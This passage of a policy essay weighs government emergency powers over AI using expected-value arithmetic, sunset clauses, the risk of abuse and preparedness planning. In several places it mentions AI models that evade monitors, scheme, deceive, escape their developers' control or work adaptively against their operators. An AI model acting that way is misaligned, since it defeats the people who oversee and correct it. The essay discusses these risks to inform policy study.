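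A sunset clause can change that second answer. If the risk of abuse builds up evenly, at 0.2 percentage points a year, then letting the power lapse after two years cuts q to 0.4 per cent and the right-hand side to $0.9 billion. But the power cannot avert a danger that arrives after it lapses, so if the danger is equally likely to arrive in any of the ten years, a two-year power does only a fifth as much good. The table shows figures for the weaker power, in billions of dollars.

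| After two years | Benefit | Cost and risk of abuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sunset clause | 2.0 | 2.5 | Refuse |
| The power lapses whatever the evidence | 0.4 | 0.9 | Refuse |
| Congress renews it out of habit | 2.0 | 2.5 | Refuse |
| Congress learns whether the danger is real and renews only if it is | 2.0 | 0.9 | Grant |

A sunset clause helps only if legislators have learned something about the danger by the time they vote on renewal. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act more than fifty times, and those renewals look more like votes taken without new information. A sunset clause for AI powers would therefore work better if an independent body had to publish evidence about the danger before each renewal.

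The result is most sensitive to p, the number people know least about. If p is 0.1 per cent, the stronger power is worth $0.3 billion, which is less than it costs. If p is 10 per cent, it is worth $30 billion, and the risk of abuse hardly matters. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude, so neither value is absurd. Two people who care equally about liberty could disagree completely about the same bill because they estimate p differently.

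### What the rule leaves out

The rule assigns a monetary value to everything, including rights that most people think a government may not violate for any benefit. If officials could avert $3 billion of expected harm by jailing a researcher without trial before she published a training method, the rule would allow it, because her lost earnings would be tiny by comparison. Nozick would say that her rights should not be weighed at all. A workable compromise is to rule out some measures and weigh only the rest, as Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights rules out torture and slavery even in emergencies.

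The rule also ignores how the cost is distributed. A cost of $0.5 billion is about $1.50 each if spread over the whole American population, but $500,000 each if it falls on 1,000 researchers who lose their careers. Compensation can offset some of that loss, but not losses of liberty, and Waldron's question about whose liberty is at stake remains.

The worst problem, which the proportionality test shares, arises when the possible harm is enormous. If each life is again valued at about $13 million, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of more than $100 quadrillion. The stronger power in the example would then pass even if the chance of danger were one in twelve million. Nobody can tell a probability of one in twelve million from one in twelve billion, so someone could justify almost any measure by describing a frightening enough danger.

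Opponents of the power can use the same arithmetic. If the power has a tiny chance of leading to a permanent worldwide tyranny, A also becomes enormous, and the rule gives no useful answer.

One remedy is to ignore risks below some minimum likelihood. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's national risk assessment does this, leaving out emerging risks judged less likely than one in 100,000 a year or more than two years away. They object that this excludes the new and uncertain risks that AI presents. It would be better to require evidence of how the harm would happen, such as a test in which a model evades its monitors, before anyone multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by its size. That would exclude pure speculation without making officials invent a precise probability.

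### False alarms, wrong diagnoses and lost benefits

Researchers who study loss of control disagree about how much their experiments prove, and past warnings about AI have a mixed record. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other warnings are hard to judge. Wasil and colleagues recall that Dario Amodei told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. The lack of any publicly known attack doesn't show that he was wrong, because he was forecasting what models could do.

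False alarms do more damage when governments act on them. In 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu, President Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign in December. The epidemic never came, and some vaccinated people developed a paralysing nerve disease. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the campaign for the government, faulted officials for deciding to make the vaccine and to use it at the same time, without settling what evidence would make them reconsider. Officials could have made the vaccine and stored it. A government worried about AI can likewise build the means to stop a model without using them.

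Officials may also recognize an emergency but mistake its cause. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which players advised the president during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A president who had retaliated against China by then would have started a second crisis without ending the first. The decision rule has no term for the harm of responding to the wrong cause, though one could add it to C.

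C should also include lost benefits, which politicians easily overlook because nobody can name the patients a delayed medicine would have saved. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) recall the complaint that stricter American drug reviews after 1962 created a "drug lag". Suppose a discovery would save 10,000 lives a year, and a pause in AI development delays it by one year. At $13 million a life, the delay costs $130 billion, far more than the harm averted in the example above.

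Defenders can reply that how much harm these mistakes do depends on which measure is taken. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 did little harm because it was brief and easy to reverse, and keeping track of chips doesn't delay any medicine. This is a good argument for limited measures, but not for halting AI research for decades. Anyone who wants such a halt has to argue that p is high enough to justify everything that would be lost.

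### Officials with AI of their own

The risk of abuse may also grow as AI improves. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI will enlarge presidential power in five ways, starting with emergency powers. Emergencies used to be temporary because wars and crises end. AI gives hostile states and criminals a constant means of attack, so a president could always point to a threat. In his example, an attack on the power grid is over in 48 hours, but the surveillance the president ordered stays in place to guard against the next attack.

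The other four ways make an emergency power more useful to whoever holds it. A government could detect and punish every breach of every law. It could flood public debate with messages written for each reader. It could make military decisions inside systems that are secret and hard to understand. It could check the work of nearly three million federal employees against the president's wishes.

The last of these is the most troubling, because officials who have to carry out an order are one of the oldest checks on it. A president who wants to persecute opponents needs thousands of people to help, and some of them will refuse, delay or call a journalist. Software may do the same work without objecting. Rozenshtein gives a small example from 2025, when the administration's Department of Government Efficiency used an open model from Meta to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning.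 Meta could not have refused, because anyone can run that model.

AI could raise both q and A in the rule, but how much depends on the power granted. An official who can order a shutdown may use that power to hurt a critic or help a friend, but gains no new ability from it. An official who runs a state laboratory, or can make a company retrain its model, gains the ability to use the model. Powers to use AI therefore need much stronger checks than powers to stop it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single US-led project, lists a coup from within among the crises the project's managers should plan for.

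Defenders of government power reply, as supporters of a halt do, that the alternative is control by a few unelected people. Wasil and colleagues imagine a company whose leaders use a powerful model to overwhelm the government. This danger is a strong reason to let officials inspect and stop models, but a poor reason to give the president exclusive control of them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating the most advanced AI as a fourth centre of power, alongside the people, the state and businesses, and dividing authority so that each can check the others. Even if one rejects their view of AI, dividing authority is a better answer to fears of company and government control than giving either one control.

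Rozenshtein somewhat overstates how weak the courts are. In an October 2025 lecture, he said that judges defer "almost automatically" when a president invokes an emergency and national security. Since then, the Supreme Court has struck down the emergency tariffs and Judge Lin has ruled against the Pentagon. But the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's other designation, and *Slaughter* gave the president more control over regulators. Rozenshtein would limit emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days without renewal and create an inspector general for AI with access to classified systems. He admits that a president could veto such limits.

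A draft bill from Anthropic would let judges decide whether to halt an AI model. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays a Politico report from October 2026, says that only the federal district court in Washington could order a halt, and only at the Commerce Department's request. A biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would have to pose an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people.

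This would reduce the risk of abuse considerably, because a president cannot dismiss a judge. However, the independent evaluators who assess the danger might depend on AI companies for their pay. The requirement of imminence also excludes most of what worries Barnett, since a better training method causes no immediate harm. That limit seems right for an order to halt a model, as long as the government has milder tools, such as reporting rules, for the earlier stages.

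### Preparing for an AI crisis

A government can also prepare for an emergency without taking sweeping powers in advance. Wasil and colleagues divide the work into detecting a threat, passing the warning to someone senior, and responding. The middle step is easy to neglect. A junior official might receive an alarming report about a model and not know whom to tell, or tell a superior who does not see why it matters. Wasil and colleagues recommend measures that take no one's liberty or property: a hotline with trained staff, a dedicated emergency unit, written plans with agreed triggers, regular drills and a clear division of responsibility among agencies.

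The players in RAND's exercises similarly wanted a response plan written beforehand, a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, and backup systems for communications and critical infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming and deception, so that organisations can agree on their responses before a crisis. China has made at least a formal start on preparing. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

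Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 abilities a government might need across many crises, such as cutting off a model's computing power. They warn against preparing for one expected disaster, as Britain did when it planned for pandemic influenza and then faced a virus that spread through people without symptoms. They rated 13 of the abilities against scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. A government could improvise only one of the 13 during a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a single gap could ruin the response.

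These results are tentative because the researchers made the ratings themselves, and at most two of them rated each ability. Still, coordination, such as deciding in advance which institution takes charge, ranked near the top under almost every method of setting priorities, and that result barely depends on p. A government can therefore start on coordination while experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

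The same pilot suggests that preparedness cannot replace extraordinary powers entirely. The abilities needed only in the most extreme scenarios were all forms of containment, applied to computing power, models, their deployment and infrastructure, and someone needs legal authority to order them. But the list is short enough that a legislature could write a narrow statute for each item instead of granting a general power over AI. Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis but were poorly equipped for loss of control, the danger that supporters of shutdown powers cite most often.

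The kind of failure partly determines how drastic the remaining powers need to be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes accidents, such as trading agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, from cases in which an AI system works against its operators. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. Officials can write the conditions beforehand, so they have no discretion to misuse during the emergency. An adversarial system would adapt to any fixed rule, so officials would have to escalate step by step, in the worst case by shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic damage.

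Preparation can make even those measures less harmful. Backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity would reduce the damage from a shutdown. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights, which would make a shutdown order more likely to work. But *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* expects leaders to order shutdowns more readily once they know the harm will be manageable. That helps in a real emergency but is dangerous in a false alarm, so a government that reduces the harm from shutdowns should also make them harder to order without evidence.
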